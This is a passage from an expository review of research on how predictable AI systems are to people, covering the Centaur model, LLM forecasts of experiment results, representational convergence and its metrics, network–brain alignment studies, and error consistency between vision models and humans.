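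A more serious problem appears when Centaur has to make choices itself, not just predict a person's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the two swap. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice will be right on most rounds. But if it plays by itself, it will keep choosing the same machine after the swap, which people don't do. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting people's choices.

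Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like results when Centaur played by itself. In a game called the horizon task, it earned about as many points as people and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. The game was designed to measure how people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this effect. Matching it is a more demanding test than matching total points, because two players can earn the same total in different ways.

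Centaur also fails in situations far from its training data. In press coverage quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers says that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behavior to Centaur's lack of the basic limits on human cognition. A brain with limited memory forgets without needing examples of forgetting, but Centaur has to learn people's limits from data and may not apply them in a new kind of test.

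*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticizes Centaur as a model of behavior "*sans* cognition", but this also shows that a system can predict people on familiar tasks without working as they do. Centaur's predictions required an enormous record of human writing and choices.

### Averages are easier than individuals

Researchers often want to know the average effect of a message or policy rather than how one person will respond. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) tested whether GPT-4 could forecast such effects. The study used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated how various Americans would respond to each version of the material, and its forecast was the difference between the average simulated responses.

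GPT-4's forecasts of the results of social science experiments correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation remained high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results.

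People also predict experimental results well when researchers combine their forecasts. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked 119 experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The experts' combined forecasts correlated at 0.87 with the results, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4. Combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors, so a single expert would usually do worse.

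However, forecasts can correlate highly with the true effects and still be far off. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is double the true effect. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology reports that GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real size. They were often good enough to pick the better message, but not to judge whether the difference was worth paying for. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

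Forecasts also get worse as the question gets more complicated. On a second set of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though expert forecasters did no better. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades young people but puts off older ones.

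### What to compare AI systems with

These results give a different baseline for each target of prediction:

| Target | Who or what predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's unspoken thoughts | Partner of 12 years on average | About 20% of possible points |
| A peer's choice between two options | Student who knows or has just met the peer | Confidence too high, typically by 10 to 15 points |
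| The next choice in a laboratory task | Centaur, given earlier choices | Typically 64% probability on the actual choice |
| Average effects in an experiment | 119 experts, combined | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Routine behavior in a known role | Anyone who knows the role | Usually right, but these studies give no figure |

Comparing a user's guesses about an AI system on an unfamiliar task with a customer's expectations of a waiter would therefore be unfair. A fairer comparison would use questions of similar difficulty and give the user about as much experience with the system as the customer has with waiters.

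In an earlier study that Binz and colleagues used to test Centaur, people predicted the moves of either human or artificial players in four economic games. They predicted the human players better, even though the researchers had matched the statistics of the two kinds of player. Centaur showed the same pattern when it made the predictions, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. This supports the familiarity argument, since the advantage did not come from human behavior being more regular. But the artificial players were not language models, which learn from human writing and might be easier for people to predict.

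Some of the aids people use to predict each other may also work differently with AI. A company can give an AI agent the role of an accountant, but the agent has no salary or professional license to lose. A user can ask the agent what it will do, but the answer helps only if the agent then does what it said. The human studies also don't cover rare, serious acts, such as fraud by a trusted employee, so they provide no baseline for the rare failures that worry security officers most.

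## Do artificial networks come to represent the world as brains do?

One premise of Cannell's case for human-like language models is that limits on computing power leave brains and artificial networks with few efficient solutions. If so, systems with very different mechanisms should develop similar representations, and departing from biology would matter less than it seems. Researchers have tested this idea by comparing networks with each other and with brains.

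### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks represent things more similarly as they become more capable, even if one network processes pictures and the other text. They think the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are both partial records of the same scene, so a network that learns enough from either kind of record should recover much the same structure.

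López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, summarize the reasons for expecting this. The argument is roughly:

1. Each task that a network must do well rules out some representations.
2. More capable networks do more tasks well, so they have fewer representations to choose from.
3. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, and more so as they grow, which narrows the choice further.
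4. So capable networks end up with similar representations, whatever their design or training data.

Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, but their argument should apply to brains too, since brains also have to do many tasks well in the same world. How far it applies depends on how much those tasks limit which representations work. If several quite different representations are good enough for all the tasks, two capable systems can still represent the world differently.

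### Two ways to compare networks

One network may have 768 units in a layer and another 4,096, and the units in one may have no counterparts in the other. Researchers therefore compare how the two networks arrange the same items relative to one another.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score for this. Let *X* be a table of one network's activity, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and let *Y* be the same for the other network. After subtracting each unit's average activity, the score is

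CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry of a table, adding up the squares and taking the square root. There is an easier way to think about the same calculation. For each network, make a square table of how similar every item is to every other item, multiplying their two lists of activity number by number and adding up the results. CKA measures how well the two square tables match, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. It is a global score because it uses every pair of items, however far apart they are.

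The mutual nearest neighbors score is local. For each item, researchers list the *k* items closest to it in each network and calculate the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all items. If *k* is 10 and six of a husky's nearest neighbors are the same in both networks, its fraction is 0.6. The distances to those neighbors don't affect the score.

Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agreed more, and follow-up studies reported the same with global scores such as CKA.

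### What two unrelated networks would score

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated networks can score far above zero on centered kernel alignment (CKA).

Suppose two "networks" are tables of random numbers, each with 1,001 items and 1,000 units. In each network's square table of similarities, the 1,001 entries that compare an item with itself are all about 1,000. The other million or so entries are randomly positive or negative, with a typical size of about 32. The squares of the self-comparisons add up to about a billion, and so do the squares of the other entries. The other entries don't match between the two networks, but the self-comparisons match almost perfectly because every item is similar to itself in any network. The matching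 entries therefore make up about half of each table's sum of squares, and CKA is about 0.5.

With mutual nearest neighbors and *k* = 10, each network's list of neighbors is in effect 10 items drawn at random from the 1,000 others. Each item on one list has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being on the other, so the expected score is only 0.01.

For random numbers, CKA comes to roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the number of units and *n* the number of items:

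| Units in each network | Expected CKA | Expected mutual nearest neighbors (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

*Scores for two unrelated networks with 1,001 items.*

More capable models usually have wider layers, so their CKA scores would tend to rise even if they had nothing in common. They also tend to have more layers, which can inflate the reported score because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers give 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

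Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling which items are paired. Suppose the items are captioned pictures, with an image model processing the pictures and a language model the captions. After shuffling, the picture of a dog might go with the caption of a bridge. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance or to the shape of the networks. They shuffle many times, find the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, and use this threshold as the new zero:

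calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. To correct for the number of layers, they shuffle all of a model's layers in the same way and take the best match each time, just as they do with the real data.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison, using 1,024 pictures with text from Wikipedia and 204 pairings of an image model with a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Several other global scores also lost their upward trend. For mutual nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the paired models matched more closely in which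 items were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It holds that networks converge on which inputs they represent as near each other. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because networks with the same overall geometry must also give each input the same neighbors, but the reverse is not true.

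### Agreement on links but not on distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbors is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The loss of convergence might therefore come from looking at the whole arrangement or from requiring the distances to match.

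To separate these, they needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. After the same calibration, this score also rose with the models' capability, so convergence isn't only local. Across the 204 pairings, the score closely tracked mutual nearest neighbors, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

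You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. On a tolerant setting, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight by 9%, and the local and global scores fell to 86% and 83% of their original values. On a stricter setting, the same difference reduces the weight by 61%, and the scores fell to 39% and 35%. On the next stricter setting, they fell to less than 6%. The upward trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative than the lower scores, because a stricter test necessarily lowers scores.

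This difference could affect behavior. Suppose a farmer has two cameras that sound an alarm at anything their networks place close enough to a typical wolf. Both networks may place a husky closer to the wolf than any other dog, but only one may place it close enough to set off the alarm. Someone who knew only that the networks share neighbors could guess which animals are likely to cause false alarms, but not whether a particular husky will.

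### How well one brain matches another

Brains differ, so a fair test compares how well a network matches a brain with how well two brains match each other. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) measured the match between brains using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Eight people had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of which nobody else in the group saw. For each person, the researchers trained a program to turn brain activity into a short list of numbers that stayed much the same whenever the person saw the same photograph again. Treating each list as a point in space, they then looked for a rotation that would line up one person's points with another's, without using any photographs that both had seen.

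They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were not used in training. After rotation, one person's response to a photograph was closest to another person's response to the same photograph 78% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% by chance. Because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, this suggests that people share much of the overall geometry, not only which responses are neighbors.

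The distances still matched only partly, with a correlation of 0.63 between two people. This can't be compared directly with the scores for networks, because the training removed much of the noise in each person's responses. But the result shows that a network can differ from any particular brain in some ways and still match it as closely as another brain does.

### Better image models stopped fitting the monkey brain better

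Most comparisons between networks and brains concern vision, and many use Brain-Score, an online benchmark. Researchers show images to monkeys and record from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing involved in recognizing objects. They show the same images to a network and fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity in one of the network's layers. They then test the formula on images left out of the fitting. The network's neural predictivity is the share of variation in the neurons' responses that the formula predicts when it uses the network's best layer.

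For years after 2013, networks that were better at recognizing objects also predicted neural responses more accurately. This was surprising because the networks were trained without brain data, and it suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain as a by-product of building better AI.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that the trend has reversed. On Brain-Score, the best neural predictivity rose until models correctly labeled about 70% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. At that point they predicted about half of the variation in IT responses, but neural predictivity fell among more accurate models.

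Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score without saying how they trained it, so Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of models from a public library, using recordings made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes. The result was similar. Of these models, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, fit the monkeys' neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

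In their third test, players of an online game highlighted the parts of a picture that helped them recognize the object in it. The researchers compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. As the networks' accuracy increased, agreement again rose up to a point and then dropped sharply. The more accurate networks relied more on features such as background textures and, in some cases, labels in the picture.

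Among the less accurate models, more training data and higher accuracy went with a better fit to the monkeys' neurons. Linsley and colleagues found no feature of design or training that explained which of the more accurate models fit better. They think these models have learned to process images in ways that brains don't. This is plausible given the results on highlighted pictures, but less certain than the decline in fit.

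The plateau probably isn't caused just by predicting neurons with weighted sums. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* used a small neural network to make the predictions instead. The predictions improved overall, but among the eight image classifiers compared, the more advanced ones still did no better than the older ones.

The decline also affects the Platonic hypothesis. As image models become more capable, the items they represent as similar increasingly match those that language models represent as similar, while their fit to monkey neurons gets worse. The two findings come from different scores and different models, so they may not conflict. But if both hold generally, the networks are converging on a way of representing the world that differs from that of primate brains, and the tasks allow more varied solutions than the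 second premise of the argument suggests.

### A high score may not pick out the brain-like models

Not all evidence points to a decline. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. V-JEPA 2, a recent video model from Meta, had the best overall scores. When the researchers scored models by how well they predicted a person's brain activity, the best ones did at least as well as predictions based on another person's brain activity.

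However, several models with very different designs and training did about equally well, so the test gives little evidence about which one works like a brain. Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement. Each region of the visual cortex is more similar to some regions than to others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A model layer that represents things as one region does should show the same pattern of similarity to the other regions.

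Every model matched these patterns less well than human brains matched each other. The V-JEPA models did especially badly in most regions, despite their high scores. Their activity predicted the earliest visual area and later ones about equally well. A good copy of the earliest area should predict the later areas less well, because they respond to more complex features. A model with many features can predict a region's activity simply because those features include the ones the region uses.

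### Using the brain to predict the model

A network that represents everything IT does, plus a great deal more, will predict IT neurons well but cannot be predicted well from them. For example, suppose a network tracks 100 features of a picture and a monkey's IT neurons track 20 of them. The network could predict every neuron perfectly, but the neurons could not be used to predict the network's other 80 features. Brain-Score would still give that network a perfect score.

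In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University therefore ran the test in both directions. They used recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. The monkeys told apart objects such as bears, cars and faces in 1,320 images with various backgrounds. Eighty people did the same kind of task, so the researchers could also compare the networks with human behavior.

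*Reverse Predictivity* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports that networks that predicted about 50% of the variation in activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex often contained many units that IT activity could not predict. Between monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions, so comparing two visual systems with a limited number of electrodes does not by itself produce the imbalance. All the electrodes were in IT, so some of the unpredictable units may still resemble neurons elsewhere in the brain.

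Muzellec and Kar also compared the 10% of units that IT predicted best with the 10% it predicted worst. The best-predicted units more accurately predicted how well people and monkeys told the objects apart. This held for four types of network, from the early AlexNet to a vision transformer. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also argues for testing in both directions, because one would compare two animals that way.

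These results provide the clearest link between representation and behavior. The part of a network that overlaps with the brain carries more information than the rest about what people will find easy or hard, but the network uses both parts to make its own decisions. The study doesn't show that the units not shared with the brain cause the network to make mistakes unlike those people make, though they are a natural place to look for the cause.

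The fit between networks and brains may be weakest when an animal has to act on what it sees. In most of these studies, monkeys just look at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings made during passive viewing and during a task in which the monkeys had to identify objects. The fit was worse during the task, although the researchers had expected it to be better because the networks had learned to recognize objects.

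### Language models and the human language network

The human language network is a set of brain regions that respond much more to language than to other things. Language models are the best available models of it, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). In some tests on single sentences, the strongest transformers predicted nearly all the variation in brain activity that was not measurement noise, even though they have no loops and learned from text alone. Researchers disagree about whether the match improves as models grow.

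López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to fit brain activity better. In a study by Antonello and colleagues, each tenfold increase in model size improved predictions of brain activity by the same amount. Two other studies in the review also found that larger models fit better.

The main objection, similar to Gröger and colleagues' point about width, is that a larger model has more numbers in each layer, and a formula with more numbers can fit brain activity better even if those numbers mean little. Lin and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same shape. After subtracting what the untrained models could predict, they found that the advantage of size shrank or even reversed.

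Larger size may also help models predict brain activity only up to a point. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, tested three families of models, with between about 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, against brain recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters did as well as the largest ones, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. This could explain part of the disagreement, since studies of larger models might miss the benefit from size that studies of small models would find.

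The pattern is similar when models train on more text. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a childhood's worth of language, fit brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training made it better at predicting words but did not improve the fit.

In *From Language to Cognition: How LLMs Outgrow the Human Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the fit can even get worse with more training. They examined 34 versions of models saved at different points in training on 300 billion tokens. The match with the language network peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then leveled off or declined. If the same holds for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its match would have peaked in the first 0.04% of its training.

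*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes that the match followed the models' formal competence, meaning their grasp of the rules and patterns of language, but not their functional competence, the ability to use language for tasks such as reasoning about a situation. Models learn the rules early and then continue to improve at other things, many of which people do outside the language network. So the decline in the match doesn't show that models become less human-like overall, since they might be growing more like other parts of the brain. But a good match with the language network is little help in predicting how a model will reason or plan, which is what most users and supervisors want to know.

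This result also has a behavioral version. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers can test whether a model assigns low probability to the same words by comparing its word probabilities with people's reading times. *Model Connectomes* (2025) did this with 179 people reading stories. The model's match with their reading times peaked early in training and then got worse, as earlier studies had found for large models trained on a lot of text. One likely reason is that a model trained on far more text than any person reads can predict words that still surprise people. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found no significant relationship between a model's size and its match with reading times.

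All these studies need access to a model's internal activity or its word probabilities, so they mostly use open models. They can't show whether the leading closed models, which also get far more reinforcement learning, resemble the brain more or less than open models do.

### Matches that have other explanations

A match between a language model and a brain doesn't have to involve language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* used 1,000 captioned photographs. Language models that received only the captions predicted activity in the visual cortex of people looking at the photographs, and did similarly well for macaques, which have no language. Some researchers had taken the match in humans as a sign that language shapes human vision, but a likelier explanation is that captions mention objects and scenes, which both species' brains respond to.

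Höfling and colleagues suggest that much of the likeness between image models and brains may come from regularities in natural scenes, such as edges and repeated textures. Any system that learns from natural scenes will pick these up. Two systems can share these general-purpose features and still use them differently to identify what is in a scene. Moderate similarity scores would then reflect the world both systems learned from rather than a shared way of solving the task.

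Similar representations are also weak evidence of similar learning. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked for backpropagation's error signals in human brain activity and found that the signals' order and location did not fit what a biologically plausible form of backpropagation would produce. They conclude that networks and brains may represent similar content but probably learn it by different mechanisms.

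Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a system is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs, in which case its appearance for the horse is a mistake, or it might represent anything dog-shaped. Correlations alone can't settle which. Landau and Keren think one has to examine how the rest of the system uses the pattern.

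The same problem affects prediction. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network that detects cows and one that detects grass will respond similarly to most farm photographs, and a similarity score based on those photographs would be high. But the networks would give different answers for a cow on a beach, which is out-of-distribution. Users most need predictions for such cases.

### What similar representations imply about behavior

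Shared neighbors give some reason to trust human intuition. When people see a system succeed at one task, they expect it to succeed at others that seem similar to them. If the system also represents those tasks as similar, what it learned from one is more likely to carry over to the others, so people's expectations will be right more often. This would help explain why people can use language models without studying how they work. The calibrated results on neighbors suggest that such agreement increases with capability, but they compare networks with each other, not with people.

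The expectation can still fail if two systems have a similar *f* but a different *g* in Feather and colleagues' formula, because they would then draw the line between "safe" and "unsafe" in different places. It can also fail if a network's decision depends on units that have no counterpart in the brain, because a person's sense of similarity would not take those units into account.

Oota and colleagues compressed language models, either by storing the weights less precisely or by deleting the smallest ones, and then trained simple classifiers to recover linguistic information from the models' activity, such as which words in a text refer to the same person. Compression made it harder to recover information about word forms, sentence structure and the links between sentences. Yet most compression methods left neural predictivity almost unchanged, as long as no more than about a quarter of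 the weights were deleted. A developer who checked only the match with the brain would have missed the damage, and a model that has lost information about who "she" refers to will probably make mistakes that the original would not.

Scores are also averages, usually over one kind of material. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* notes that researchers often fit and test their models on images from a single domain, such as photographs of natural objects. An average over ordinary photographs can stay high even if the network and the brain respond quite differently to one picture in a thousand. Such an average would hide failures like the one in which faint noise made a network label a chihuahua as a microwave.

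For these reasons, Höfling and colleagues say a high score may be enough for using a network to predict brain activity, but they want stricter tests, including experiments that intervene on the system, for claims that it works like a brain. Predicting a network's behavior requires different evidence, such as which decisions change when a researcher switches off the units that the brain does not share. Error consistency is a more direct test because it compares the behavior itself, measuring how often two systems fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

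## Do AI systems make the mistakes that people make?

Suppose a person and a network each label 100 photographs and get 80 right. If they got the same 20 wrong, anyone who knows where people struggle can also predict where the network will. But if their mistakes don't overlap, someone who expected the network to repeat the person's mistakes would be wrong about 40 photographs, even though the two are equally accurate.

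### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a score that separates these cases. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a measure that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. Here it compares whether each observer got each item right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, they agree by chance on *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of the items. For two observers who are each 80% accurate, that is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. If they agree on 76%, κ is the excess over chance, 0.08, divided by the excess that perfect agreement would give, 0.32, which is 0.25. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

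If a person and a network each fail on 20 of 100 photographs, a κ of 0.25 means that they both fail on eight of them, compared with about four if their errors were unrelated. The network therefore fails on 40% of the photographs that the person gets wrong, twice its usual rate. Knowing the person's errors helps somewhat in predicting the network's, but the network still gets 12 of those 20 photographs right and fails on 12 that the person got right.

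Raw agreement between AI systems and people would be a misleading measure of whether they make the same mistakes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of items, even if they never get the same item wrong.

Error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for an oven, that counts as agreement. A stricter score, misclassification agreement, covers only the items that both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. Like error consistency, it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

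Accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Suppose that, on 100 photographs, a person is right about 80 and a network about 90. κ is highest if the person also gets all ten of the network's errors wrong. They then agree on 90% of the photographs, against 74% expected by chance, so κ is 0.62. A network that never fails has a κ of 0. A very accurate network will score low, but that doesn't make it unpredictable, since a forecast that it will be right is nearly always correct.

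A high score also doesn't establish that two systems work alike. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested how often a system can be identified from its behavior. They fitted 20 vision models to millions of human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. Then they had one model at a time generate artificial judgments and refitted all 20 to those. Even with millions of artificial judgments, the model that generated them was the best predictor less than 80% of the time.

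### Distorted photographs

Early results showed a wide gap between the mistakes of AI systems and those of people. In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small filters everywhere. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. On the shape-and-texture pictures, ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.07 with people, while people scored 0.33 with each other. CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections inspired by the brain, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. A network's mistakes could thus be predicted fairly well from another network's mistakes, but hardly at all from a person's.

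The 2021 study introduced a public benchmark for this kind of comparison, model-vs-human, with 17 sets of distorted images and 85,120 answers from 90 people. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and chose among 16 categories such as "chair" or "dog". The best of 52 models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. They still made different errors from people, although training on more images often made the errors more similar.

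It is hard to compare distortions in such a benchmark, because nobody can say how much blur equals how much loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore rescaled them by how hard people find them. They converted each accuracy *a* into its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and calculated

difficulty score = (average logit with the distortion − average logit without it) / (standard deviation without it).

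Without distortion, the average logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct), and the standard deviation was 0.28. Any distortion, whether blur or noise, that cuts people's accuracy to 50% has a logit of 0, so its score is −2.14/0.28, or about −7.6. Xu and colleagues used the scores to sort the distortions into four groups, from almost none to extreme. They set the extreme group aside because people were only guessing there.

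They then tested 31 models: convolutional networks, vision transformers (which cut an image into patches and relate them by attention), and vision-language models (which learn from images paired with text). For each model, they combined error consistency with misclassification agreement and divided the result by the agreement between people.

Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like, though no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on mild distortions, but less human-like ones on severe distortions. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Someone who had learned which errors a convolutional network makes on slightly blurred pictures would therefore be poorly prepared to predict its errors on very blurred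 ones.

The kinds of model also differ in their training data, so design may not explain the differences between them. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are older and much less capable than current chatbots that accept images.

### Blurring the picture makes a network look more human

Until recently, the most human-like errors on the benchmark came from Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to label pictures. Its error consistency with people was 0.31. One explanation was that learning to generate images gives a system more human-like vision.

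Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's humanlike errors. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before labeling it, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the test images for an ordinary CLIP model, without retraining it, its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. If the network and the people are each 80% accurate, the network's chance of also mislabeling a picture that a person mislabels rises from about 42% to 50%, compared with 54% for another person.

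Blurring the images didn't change the network's weights, so a more human-like score doesn't require more human-like processing inside the network. The blur does resemble a biological process, because the eye and the first stages of visual processing lose fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse. The blur that worked best removed about as much detail as they do in a fifth of a second. Part of the gap between networks and people in earlier studies may therefore have come from giving networks details that people had no time to see. A user with unlimited time to look at a picture may find a network's errors stranger than the benchmark suggests.

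Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible error consistency on the benchmark is 0.67, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

Better networks look less human for reasons beyond this limit. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) used a measure that doesn't depend on counting errors. For each picture, it calculated how strongly a system's internal activity leaned toward one category over another, such as "car" over "boat", and correlated this across systems. Two monkeys' visual cortices correlated at 0.57, while 43 networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to correlate less with the monkeys. Training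 on larger sets of images didn't help, although it did in the 2021 results on error consistency.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models have partly closed the gap on at least one task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bears and bicycles, and compared their answers with those ten people had given in an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the error consistency between people (0.49).

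| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16, an older vision transformer | 76% | 0.22 |

*Selected results on silhouettes.*

GPT-5.5 and the older vision transformer were equally accurate, but GPT-5.5's errors were much more like people's. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the group of ten people about as well as the most typical person in it did. But the next version scored far lower, so users who have a sense of where one version goes wrong may not be able to predict the next version's mistakes.

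Similarity to people on one task also didn't carry over to other tasks. When the models had to pick the odd one out of three objects, Claude Opus 4.6 made the most common human choice 40% of the time, compared with 39% for always picking the object in the same position.

These rankings are uncertain because 80 silhouettes produce few errors to compare. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but the measure is often too noisy to separate one model from another. The spread among the 45 models is better evidence than any one model's rank. Accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of only 0.38, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it gets the same silhouettes wrong as people do.

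Tests with open-ended answers point to a subtler difference. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) examined how models describe scenes. Earlier models often missed objects, misidentified them or made them up. In recent models, only one type of error remained significant, and it suggests that they sometimes base a description on different parts of the picture than people do. Of all the error types, this one also had the smallest effect on how much models' descriptions differed from people's. Someone reading the descriptions would therefore be unlikely to notice it until the usual clues in a picture were misleading.

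### Adversarial images

The best-known examples of inhuman mistakes are responses to adversarial images, which people design to make a network fail. Some are ordinary pictures with small changes, like the picture of a chihuahua that a classifier labeled a microwave. Others, called fooling images, are meaningless patterns that a network labels as familiar objects.

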